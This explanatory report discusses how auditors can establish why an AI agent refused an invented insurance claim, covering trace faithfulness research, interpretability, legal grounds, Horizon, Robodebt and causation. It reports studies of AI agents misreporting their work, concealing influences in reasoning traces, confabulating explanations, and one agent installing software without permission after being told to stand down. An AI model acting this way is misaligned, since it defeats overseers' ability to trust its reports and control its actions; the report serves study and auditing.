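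Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the Santa Monica collision. The case of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, shows what can happen when a company leaves out information. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to move out of traffic.

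California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video rather than describe the dragging themselves, but that internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

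A reference-driver simulation based on the shortened account could have been technically sound and still missed the Cruise car's worst behaviour. Such a comparison normally ends at first impact, where the car may have done no worse than a human. The clearest difference came afterwards, since Exponent found that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. NHTSA is also investigating what Waymo's car did after hitting the girl in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker in Michigan called 911 before directing it to the kerb.

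## What explanations, reasoning traces and model internals can prove

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met the regulators, so investigators could later ask what they remembered. An AI agent has no comparable memory of a decision. The auditor of the refused claim can still ask the agent why it refused, read its reasoning trace, run software that scores the influence of each input, or have an expert look inside the model. Each method can produce what looks like a reason for the refusal, but some are much better evidence than others.

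### Asking the model why

When the auditor types "Why did you refuse this claim?", the software adds the question to earlier text, which may be the whole trace or only the refusal letter. The calculations behind the refusal are normally gone by then, so the model writes a new account of the refusal based on that text. If the developer has since updated the model, a different model writes the account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can also vary between identical runs.

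A model that re-reads its own trace repeats many of the same calculations, so it could in principle have information about them that an outsider lacks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in two small models. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, then trained the other model on the same data to make the same predictions. The other model did just as well. Earlier experiments on this question had mixed results.

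A model can also give an innocuous explanation for a decision that had an objectionable cause. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a sentence in the model's reasoning trace telling it to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein. The reason given was either that the model hated humans or something milder. The expected name appeared in over 99% of answers without the planted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason. When asked why the name was missing, the models acknowledged the hateful reason in only 1% to 18% of cases and the milder one in 14% to 71%. One model explained that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who deserved a mention. The planted sentence wasn't the model's own reasoning, so the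 experiment may exaggerate the problem.

An agent can give two different accounts of the same event. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university laboratory that installed 107 software components without permission, six hours after being told to stand down. The agent first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component. In a later structured interview, it described the event as a breach of policy. Cuadros and Maiga based their timeline on system logs and treated the interview as a self-report. They recommend structured questions over unprompted accounts, though such questions can lead the model towards the interviewer's theory.

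Agents' routine reports leave out most of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the closing messages of coding agents with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A summary should be short, so leaving actions out isn't dishonest in itself. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't determine how often the reports were false, because the AI model they used to check claims accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a human reader accepted only 36.

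Self-explanations contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict its behaviour on similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so an observer who would otherwise get 30 cases in 100 wrong would get about 20 wrong. Such explanations are useful for choosing what to test, but too unreliable to establish why the agent refused a particular claim.

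### What a reasoning trace leaves out

The reasoning trace is in the context window when the model decides, so it can influence the outcome, as the planted sentences did, but it doesn't always. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace), Saffarini inserted errors into the traces of eleven frontier models, and the answer stayed the same in roughly a fifth of trials.

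A bigger concern for an auditor is an influence that never appears in the trace. Anthropic tested for this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably swayed it, and they checked whether the trace acknowledged this:

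acknowledgment rate = swayed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all swayed answers.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that swayed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Across 10,276 swayed answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time. A rougher keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87% of traces and 29% of final answers, so an auditor who receives only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

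More recent models still follow hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on research at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that all 30 models it covers, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sometimes followed wrong hints. Anthropic's documents had suggested that such tests no longer worked because its newer models hardly used the hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI publishes only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may leave out mentions of the hints.

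These percentages also depend on who reads the traces. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, partly because the hints were more explicit. The Redwood post also reports a failure to reproduce Anthropic's figure, and found that an older Claude model identified far fewer acknowledgments than a newer one in the same transcripts. An auditor can't simply look up a model's rate, because no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of such tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

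In the refused claim, the outdated policy reached the agent through a search tool, which may make the trace less informative. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political ones, and then asked for an opinion. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. If half of all answers follow the clue and 40% of those have a trace that records the decision, 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of all answers follow it with no record of the decision. An agent is supposed to use policy documents, so it is probably more likely to record relying on one than tailoring an answer to a user's politics.

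A mention in the trace is better evidence than an omission. Suppose the agent's traces mention the ambiguous answer in 70% of runs where it affected the refusal and in 20% of runs where it didn't. A mention then multiplies the odds that the answer mattered by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and an omission multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.4. If the odds start even, the probability rises to 78% after a mention and falls to 27% after an omission. The hint experiments estimate only the first rate, because they count only answers that the hint changed. An auditor also needs the second rate to calculate how much a mention changes the probability.

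A trace can also contain false statements about the conversation. In one experiment in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the user asked a small model for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the concept of antibiotics inside the model. Its trace then falsely described the user correcting the request to antibiotics. An auditor should check each statement in a trace against the log. If the refused claim's trace contains "I checked that the policy is current", there should be a date in the context window or a tool call that looked for one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that, with checks of this kind, an agent's stated reasons are worth keeping for the same reason as a doctor's case notes.

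### Scores for each input

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a decision. They suit models that work from a fixed list of inputs, so suppose the insurer had used a simple scoring model instead of the agent:

score = 5 × number of earlier claims + number of days taken to file.

The insurer refuses any claim that scores 30 or more. The claimant has made 3 earlier claims and took 20 days to file, which gives a score of 35. The average claimant scores 15.

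LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP starts from an average case and switches the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time. It averages each input's effect over every possible order of switches. For a formula as simple as this one, an input's SHAP score is its multiplier times the input's distance from its average.

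| Input | Claimant | Average | LIME (points per unit) | SHAP (points above average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier claims | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Days taken to file | 20 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

LIME ranks the earlier claims first, and SHAP ranks the delay first. Both calculations are correct, but LIME measures how sensitive the score is to one more claim or day, while SHAP measures what set this claimant apart from the average. SHAP scores also depend on the comparison group. If the insurer compares the claimant only with people who also took 20 days, the score for the delay drops from 15 to zero. An expert who reports such scores should state the method and the comparison group, and ideally should have chosen both before seeing the results.

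These methods can also make a biased model look fair. They query the model with artificial cases, some of which match no real claimant, such as a 25-year-old with 40 years of membership. A dishonest developer could build a model that recognises such cases and scores them by a harmless rule, but refuses real claimants because of their postcode. The attribution scores would then give the postcode little weight. Comparing decisions on real past claims from different postcodes would be a better test.

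A score for each word means little by itself when an agent reads thousands of words. Sardianos and colleagues would use such scores only to choose which counterfactual tests to run.

### A counterfactual explanation of a refusal

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. If x is the original case, f(x) the decision and d a measure of distance, the method looks for the case x′ that

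minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Under the insurer's scoring formula, filing on day 14 instead of day 20 lowers the score from 35 to 29, and the insurer approves the claim. Having one earlier claim instead of three lowers it to 25, which also leads to approval. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the expert defines distance, so an insurer could choose the explanation that suits it.

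Suppose an insurer tells a claimant that it would have approved the claim if it had been filed six days sooner. If the policy requires claims within 14 days, the refusal was right. If it allows 30 days, the model should not have counted the delay against the claimant, and the refusal may be wrong. The explanation is true in both cases because it only describes what would have changed the result, so the claimant needs the policy to determine whether the refusal was correct.

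Investigators can confirm such an explanation of a language model's behavior by editing the input text and running the model again, as the auditor did by swapping the policy documents. Karvonen and colleagues used this method on a mistake by Google's Gemma model, which misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. This result is good evidence that the names misled the model, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test.

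### Looking inside the model

An expert who has the model's weights can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on such recordings. The developer could train a probe to distinguish current documents from expired ones, then apply it to a re-run of the claim to test whether the activations contained the information that the 2021 policy had expired. A positive result would count against the explanation that the agent overlooked the expiry date, but it wouldn't show that the information affected the decision, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

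Tools that read a model's activations have done well in staged audits, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden habit and investigators try to find it. In one kind of audit, the model keeps a secret word. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a successful strategy was to look for concepts that were active as the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

The tools did much worse on behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked it whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Its predictions were no better with any of three activation-reading tools than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted habit appears as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the text. If they are right, such tools would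 help more with suspected sabotage than with the refused claim.

In one of a few published cases of real debugging, a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. An activation-reading tool pointed to fine-tuning examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues note that an AI model could guess this cause just from a description of the behaviour. The faulty examples would be much better evidence than the tool's output, and an outside expert could read them without understanding the tool.

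Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples that led to an output. The ideal test would be to remove an example, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect mathematically. Comparing the model's weights with those of a known good version is simpler. It can show that the model changed, and in which parts, but not what the change does.

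Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat results from all these methods as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause, partly because outsiders can rarely reproduce them. Even an opposing expert with the same weights and training data would often need a lot of computing power to check a result, and a judge would have to follow a highly technical method. Staged audits can provide an error rate because the researchers know what they planted, but the results for ordinary behaviour suggest that this rate wouldn't apply to most real cases.

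A developer that blames particular fine-tuning examples for a decision could make the claim easier to check by repeating the fine-tuning without them. It would start from the model as it was before fine-tuning, then let an independent expert re-run the disputed decision on both versions. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the court would only need to compare how often each version makes the disputed decision.

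### Ranking the evidence

For a decision like the refused claim, where the likely causes are in the documents and instructions, a reasonable ranking from strongest to weakest is:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can support in a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual explanation confirmed by re-running | That the changed factor affected the decision |
| 2 | Reasoning trace | That the model wrote down a consideration before deciding; a silence proves little |
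| 3 | Training-data attribution and weight comparison | That the model changed, or which training examples to examine |
| 4 | Probes | That the model contained certain information |
| 5 | LIME and SHAP scores | Which inputs to test first |
| 6 | The model's answer when asked afterwards | A lead to check against the log |

If the auditor suspects that someone tampered with the model, weight comparison and training-data attribution should move up to second place, because a sabotaged model's reasoning trace may look normal.

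## Deciding whether the decision stands

The replays of the refused claim are strong evidence that the outdated policy led the agent to refuse it, but they don't show that the refusal was wrong. To decide whether it was, the auditor compares the refusal with the contract, the law and the claimant's circumstances. The auditor can often do this without knowing why the agent refused the claim.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

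A decision can be invalid for at least six reasons, and each needs its own evidence:

| Ground | What the auditor asks | How it could arise in the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Did the decision rest on something untrue? | The agent misread the ambiguous answer |
| Wrong rule | Did it apply the terms in force at the time? | The agent used the 2021 policy |
| No authority | Could this person or system make this decision? | The employee wasn't allowed to approve refusals of this size |
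| Unfair procedure | Could the affected person respond, and did anyone consider the response? | Nobody asked the claimant what the answer meant |
| Unlawful discrimination | Did it depend on a protected characteristic, or disadvantage a protected group without justification? | The agent refuses people with foreign names more often |
| Result outside the permissible range | Could any competent person have decided this way? | The policy names the treatment as covered |

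These grounds come mostly from the law on public bodies, whose decisions a court can set aside solely because the process was defective. A private insurer's duty to pay depends instead on its contract. If the claimant sues for the 4,000 euros, the court will mainly ask whether the policy covers the treatment. The unfair procedure may matter more to a regulator.

The permissible range matters most for decisions that involve judgement. Two good doctors might rank the same patient differently on a hospital waiting list, so an auditor who would have chosen a third ranking has no reason to overturn either. The range matters less when the decision is whether an insurance policy covers a treatment, because that question usually has one right answer, which the auditor can check directly.

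Discrimination is the hardest ground to establish from a single file, because it usually shows only in comparison with other people's cases. To ease this difficulty, EU equality law requires the company to disprove discrimination by race or sex once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it.

### Right outcomes from bad processes

If the current policy also excludes the treatment, the refusal was right even though the process was bad. An employee could also apply the current policy carefully and still refuse a claim that the insurer should have paid, because the claimant's doctor had entered the wrong treatment code on the form.

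Legal systems differ on whether to overturn a correct result that came from a bad process. English courts must normally refuse to overturn a public body's decision if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. This avoids a pointless second decision, but a bad process can also leave gaps in the evidence. If nobody asked the claimant about an ambiguous answer, for example, the records may lack the fact that would change the result. The auditor should ask the claimant about it before concluding that the error made no difference.

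### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. In most civil disputes in English-speaking countries, a party has to show that its version is more likely than not (a probability above 50%). Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard with no agreed number.

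In an insurance dispute, the claimant generally has to prove that the loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to prove any exclusion it relies on, so the insurer pays if the evidence on an exclusion is evenly balanced. EU consumer law also requires courts to read an unclear standard term in the consumer's favour. Here the unclear text is the claimant's answer, not a term, but the claimant has a similar argument if the insurer's question was badly worded.

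When a record is missing, the auditor should first find out whether anyone had a duty to keep it or had promised to. If the insurer promised to log every context window and this one is missing, the auditor can reasonably infer that it might have harmed the insurer's case, particularly if the neighbouring records survive. If nobody ever logged context windows, the auditor can infer little about this claim from the gap, though the lack of logging may itself be a failing. Either way, the auditor should report which finding the gap prevents. Without the context window, the auditor may be unable to say why the agent ignored the date, but a person can still read the form and the current policy and decide whether to pay.

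When the record is ambiguous, the auditor sets out the possible readings, looks for evidence that distinguishes between them, and, if none exists, applies the burden of proof openly. It would be a mistake to assume instead that the software probably worked.

### The Horizon convictions

British courts made that assumption for years. Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much money each Post Office branch should hold. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often concluded that the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, had taken the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from a system that wasn't working properly, according to the Law Gazette.

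Section 69 of a 1984 act required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could use its records. Computer Weekly recounts that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted in 1995 on replacing that requirement with a presumption that computers work. The Post Office was one of the prosecuting organisations that responded. Parliament then repealed the section. Under the rule that followed, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

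The lawyer Stephen Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for challenging the presumption is low in principle, and that after a successful challenge the party relying on the computer has to prove its reliability. But a subpostmaster who suspected a fault needed the error records, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. The Court of Appeal found serious failures of disclosure when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and proper disclosure might have prevented the convictions without any change to the presumption. But the presumption gave the Post Office less reason to look for faults, and defendants can hardly ask for documents they don't know exist.

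The presumption also encourages a statistical mistake. Suppose software reports a false shortfall at 20 of 10,000 branches (0.2%) in a year, and thefts cause real shortfalls at another 20. The software is correct for about 99.8% of honest branches, but about half the shortfalls it reports are false. A prosecutor who knows only that the software reported a shortfall has roughly even odds of accusing an innocent person. The system's general reliability is therefore poor evidence of guilt, and the prosecutor needs independent evidence that money is missing.

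### Where reform of the presumption stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the rule in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed putting the burden on the prosecution and varying the scrutiny by type of system, with AI in the most demanding tier. In February 2026 a justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told the House of Lords that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she resisted an amendment that would have restored something like the old section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). She said that computer evidence now includes text messages, emails and medical records, and that having to prove the reliability of all of it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill.

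The sponsors returned in March with a narrower version, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. That seems to answer most of the minister's objection, since few defendants dispute that a text message is genuine. The sponsors withdrew it after discussions with the minister about changing the rules of court instead. Any change to the rules will have to address a question raised by another supporter, Baroness Kidron, who asked how someone accused on the basis of a software fault could make their case without proper access to the system.

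There is little sign so far of the promised changes to the rules. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) and *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. At the June meeting, the members agreed that their rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so it is doubtful whether rules of court could abolish it, though they could make it easier to challenge. The presumption appears to still be in force.

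In the United States, a proposed Rule 707 would address the reliability of evidence from machine-learning systems. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May included options to revise it, seek another round of comments or study the issue further.

A presumption of correct operation would be even harder to apply to the insurer's agent than to Horizon. In the invented replays, the same agent with the same 2021 policy refused the claim in 46 runs and did not refuse it in the other four. The software could have run without a fault every time, so the auditor could not use proof that it was working to determine which result was right.

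### Robodebt and the errors that nobody appealed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why an organisation that loses one appeal should look for other cases with the same error. From 2015, the government used tax records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but tax records covered the whole year, so the system often divided annual income by 26 and used the result as a person's income for every fortnight.

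The error is easy to see with simplified figures. A student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then has no income and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging shows an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150, the system calculates an overpayment of

13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = 2,275 dollars,

although the student owes nothing. The government then expected people to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. The scheme combined wrong facts, a calculation with no legal basis and a reversal of the burden of proof.

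In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and he made similar rulings later that year. The department didn't appeal, and it continued to use averaging in other cases. An appeal would have led to a published decision at a higher level. Without one, people with identical debts had no easy way to learn of Carney's reasoning. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

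The ruling in March 2017 concerned a formula, so it cast doubt on every debt that depended on it. The department could have found the other averaged debts in its own records that year. But if a claimant wins an appeal because a doctor sent a missing letter, the insurer learns little about its other refusals. After each successful appeal, someone should therefore record why it succeeded and check whether the same document, instruction or calculation affected other people.

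### Rights to contest a decision in the EU

EU law gives people several overlapping rights against automated decisions, but they vary a good deal in strength:

| Right | What the affected person can get | Does it cover the refused claim? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Probably, if the approval was a formality |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review by a person, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision | Probably, on the same condition |
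| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | An internal appeal, then an independent dispute body | No, it covers online platforms |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If they use health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a health insurer can seldom rely on the contract alone.

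In the SCHUFA case, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank wouldn't have had the information to give one.

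The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025 concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Telling her how the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

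That kind of explanation could mislead the insurance claimant. The insurer might truthfully say that a clearer answer on the form would have led to an approval. But an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result could leave out the 2021 policy, which isn't personal data. The claimant should also ask which documents the agent used, since they were part of the procedure actually applied.

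In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also describes the current rule as a ban with limited exceptions and says the proposal would change it. In February, the member states' negotiators circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The proposal doesn't appear to have become law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

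The AI Act changed in 2026, and the delay to its high-risk rules affects Article 86 in the same way as the incident-reporting duty in Article 73. Article 86 therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, it wouldn't clearly cover claims handling, and it gives people a right to an explanation rather than to a new decision. People also need to know that a system was involved. Digital Policy Alert (2026) notes that the May agreement on the amendments set fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them.

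The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to accept users' complaints for at least six months after a decision, and to reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform can't rely only on a second algorithm to confirm the first one's decision. The user can then turn to an independent dispute body.

### Whether a 12-second approval counts

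The insurer will probably say that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee approved the refusal. European data protection authorities have warned companies against this kind of argument since 2018. Their guidelines require more than a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

People read roughly 240 words a minute, so the employee could have read about 48 words in 12 seconds, which isn't enough to cover the draft, the form and the relevant policy clause. An experienced employee could recognise an obvious case at a glance, such as a claim on a policy that had already ended, but a claim with an ambiguous answer isn't obvious. Unless the employee had studied the file earlier, the approval almost certainly doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

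The auditor should still check more than the time, because an employee who spends ten minutes on a draft with no power to change it isn't providing meaningful review either. The insurer's logs should show whether the form was on the screen and how often this employee altered a draft. If 1% of the agent's drafts are wrong and the employee has approved 600 in a row, the chance that all 600 were right is 0.99^600, or about one in 400, which would be good evidence that the employee wasn't catching errors. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the insurer has to show that the review was real.

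If a person approved the refusal only as a formality, it was an automated decision, and probably unlawful unless the claimant had explicitly consented to automated processing of their health data. The claimant can demand review by a person, but the policy may still not cover the treatment.

### Choosing a remedy

If the current policy clearly covers the treatment, the insurer should reverse the refusal and pay. A second review would only delay the payment. But a quick reversal can also end the investigation, because a claimant who has received 4,000 euros has little reason to ask about the document archive.

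If the result depends on what the claimant meant, someone other than the employee who approved the draft should decide the claim afresh. That person needs the original form, the current policy, the claimant's clarification and the power to approve the claim. It would also help to withhold the agent's refusal until they have reached a view, because wrong suggestions strongly affected even experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The new decision may also be a refusal, but the claimant will be able to check its reasons against the right policy.

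Paying the claim late may not repair the harm. If the claimant delayed treatment and got sicker, they may also seek compensation, and whether they receive it depends on liability law.

Other people's claims require a separate remedy. Suppose a search of the logs finds 300 refusals based on the 2021 policy. If the insurer invites those claimants to appeal, and they do so at the 11.5% rate seen in Medicare Advantage, only about 35 will appeal. The insurer should reopen all 300 itself and decide each under the terms that applied. It may also find claims that it approved only because of the old policy. Before trying to recover that money, it should prove each overpayment from the individual file, which the Robodebt scheme failed to do.

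Reviewing each case separately can take too long when there are many cases, or when the people affected are old or ill. In 2024 the UK Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions at once, accepting that a few guilty people might benefit. But the act covered only cases brought by certain prosecutors, which excluded the Department for Work and Pensions. That department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, and was still delaying its reviews in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). People convicted over Capture, an earlier Post Office system, also had to appeal separately. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for them, told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal.

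## Dividing responsibility among several causes

Suppose the auditor finds that the current policy covers the treatment, so the refusal was wrong. The insurer's archive, the software company's agent, the employee's approval and the claimant's ambiguous answer may all have contributed, so each of the four parties can blame the other three. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much each cause mattered, but these measures can't show who deserves blame.

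### When either cause would have been enough

Under the simplest test of causation, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The auditor applied this test to the outdated policy by replaying the decision with the current edition. In these replays the agent hardly ever refused the claim, so the old policy was very probably a "but-for" cause.

The but-for test gives the wrong result when two causes were each sufficient. Suppose instead that either the old policy or the ambiguous answer alone would have led the agent to refuse the claim. Correcting only the policy or clarifying only the answer wouldn't have prevented the refusal, so neither passes the test, although it would be absurd to conclude that nothing caused the refusal.

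British insurers used this weakness to resist claims from businesses that lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of their policies covered losses from disease within a set distance of the business, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the local cases. According to a summary of *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court disagreed. It held that every case in the country by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure, so a business had to show only one case within the radius. The court also rejected weighing the local cases against all the others, because it considered this unworkable and unreasonable.

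One alternative from legal theory is the NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends this test for incidents involving AI. If the old policy was enough by itself for a refusal, it forms a sufficient set with one element and passes the test. The ambiguous answer passes in the same way.

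### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more precise definition of an "actual cause". They represent an incident as a set of variables, with equations for how each variable depends on the others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would have depended on the event under some arrangement of the other variables, even one that never occurred. Two further conditions narrow the definition. With the event in place, the outcome must still occur under that arrangement, even when any of the remaining variables return to their real values. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts.

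Chockler and Halpern illustrate this in *Responsibility and Blame* with two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle. It is still an actual cause because, if Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. Billy's throw isn't a cause. His rock never hit the bottle, and if that fact is held fixed, his throw makes no difference even when Suzy is supposed not to have thrown.

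The same situation can arise in an agent's log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for auditing teams of AI agents and robots, tested partly on pairs of simulated incidents with identical message records. In one incident, two commands took effect, while in the other, one of the commands was locked out before it could affect the machinery. An auditor could not tell these incidents apart from the messages alone, and so also needs evidence of what each command physically did.

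Chockler and Halpern turn the definition into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k).

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, at which point one voter's choice would decide it, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is zero and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the old policy and the ambiguous answer were each enough to produce the refusal, each has a degree of 1/2.

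These degrees add up to 6 for the winning side of the 6–5 election and to about 1.8 for the 11–0 election, rather than to 1, so an insurer couldn't use them as shares to divide a bill for 4,000 euros.

The result also depends on which possibilities the investigator includes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers two voters who both back the winner, one controlling 1,000 votes and the other controlling one. If the first voter must cast all 1,000 votes together, only that voter caused the victory. If the first voter could have split them, the second voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 500–500 split would have made the single vote decisive.

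*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later narrowed the definition by allowing the investigator to hold other variables only at their actual values. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together are then a cause, and a single vote is only part of one. Researchers disagree about how to grade causes under this version. Du and Chen count the members of the joint cause, plus anything held fixed, and again get 1/6. Sardianos and colleagues consider the original formula inapplicable and report the number of agents held fixed as a separate figure.

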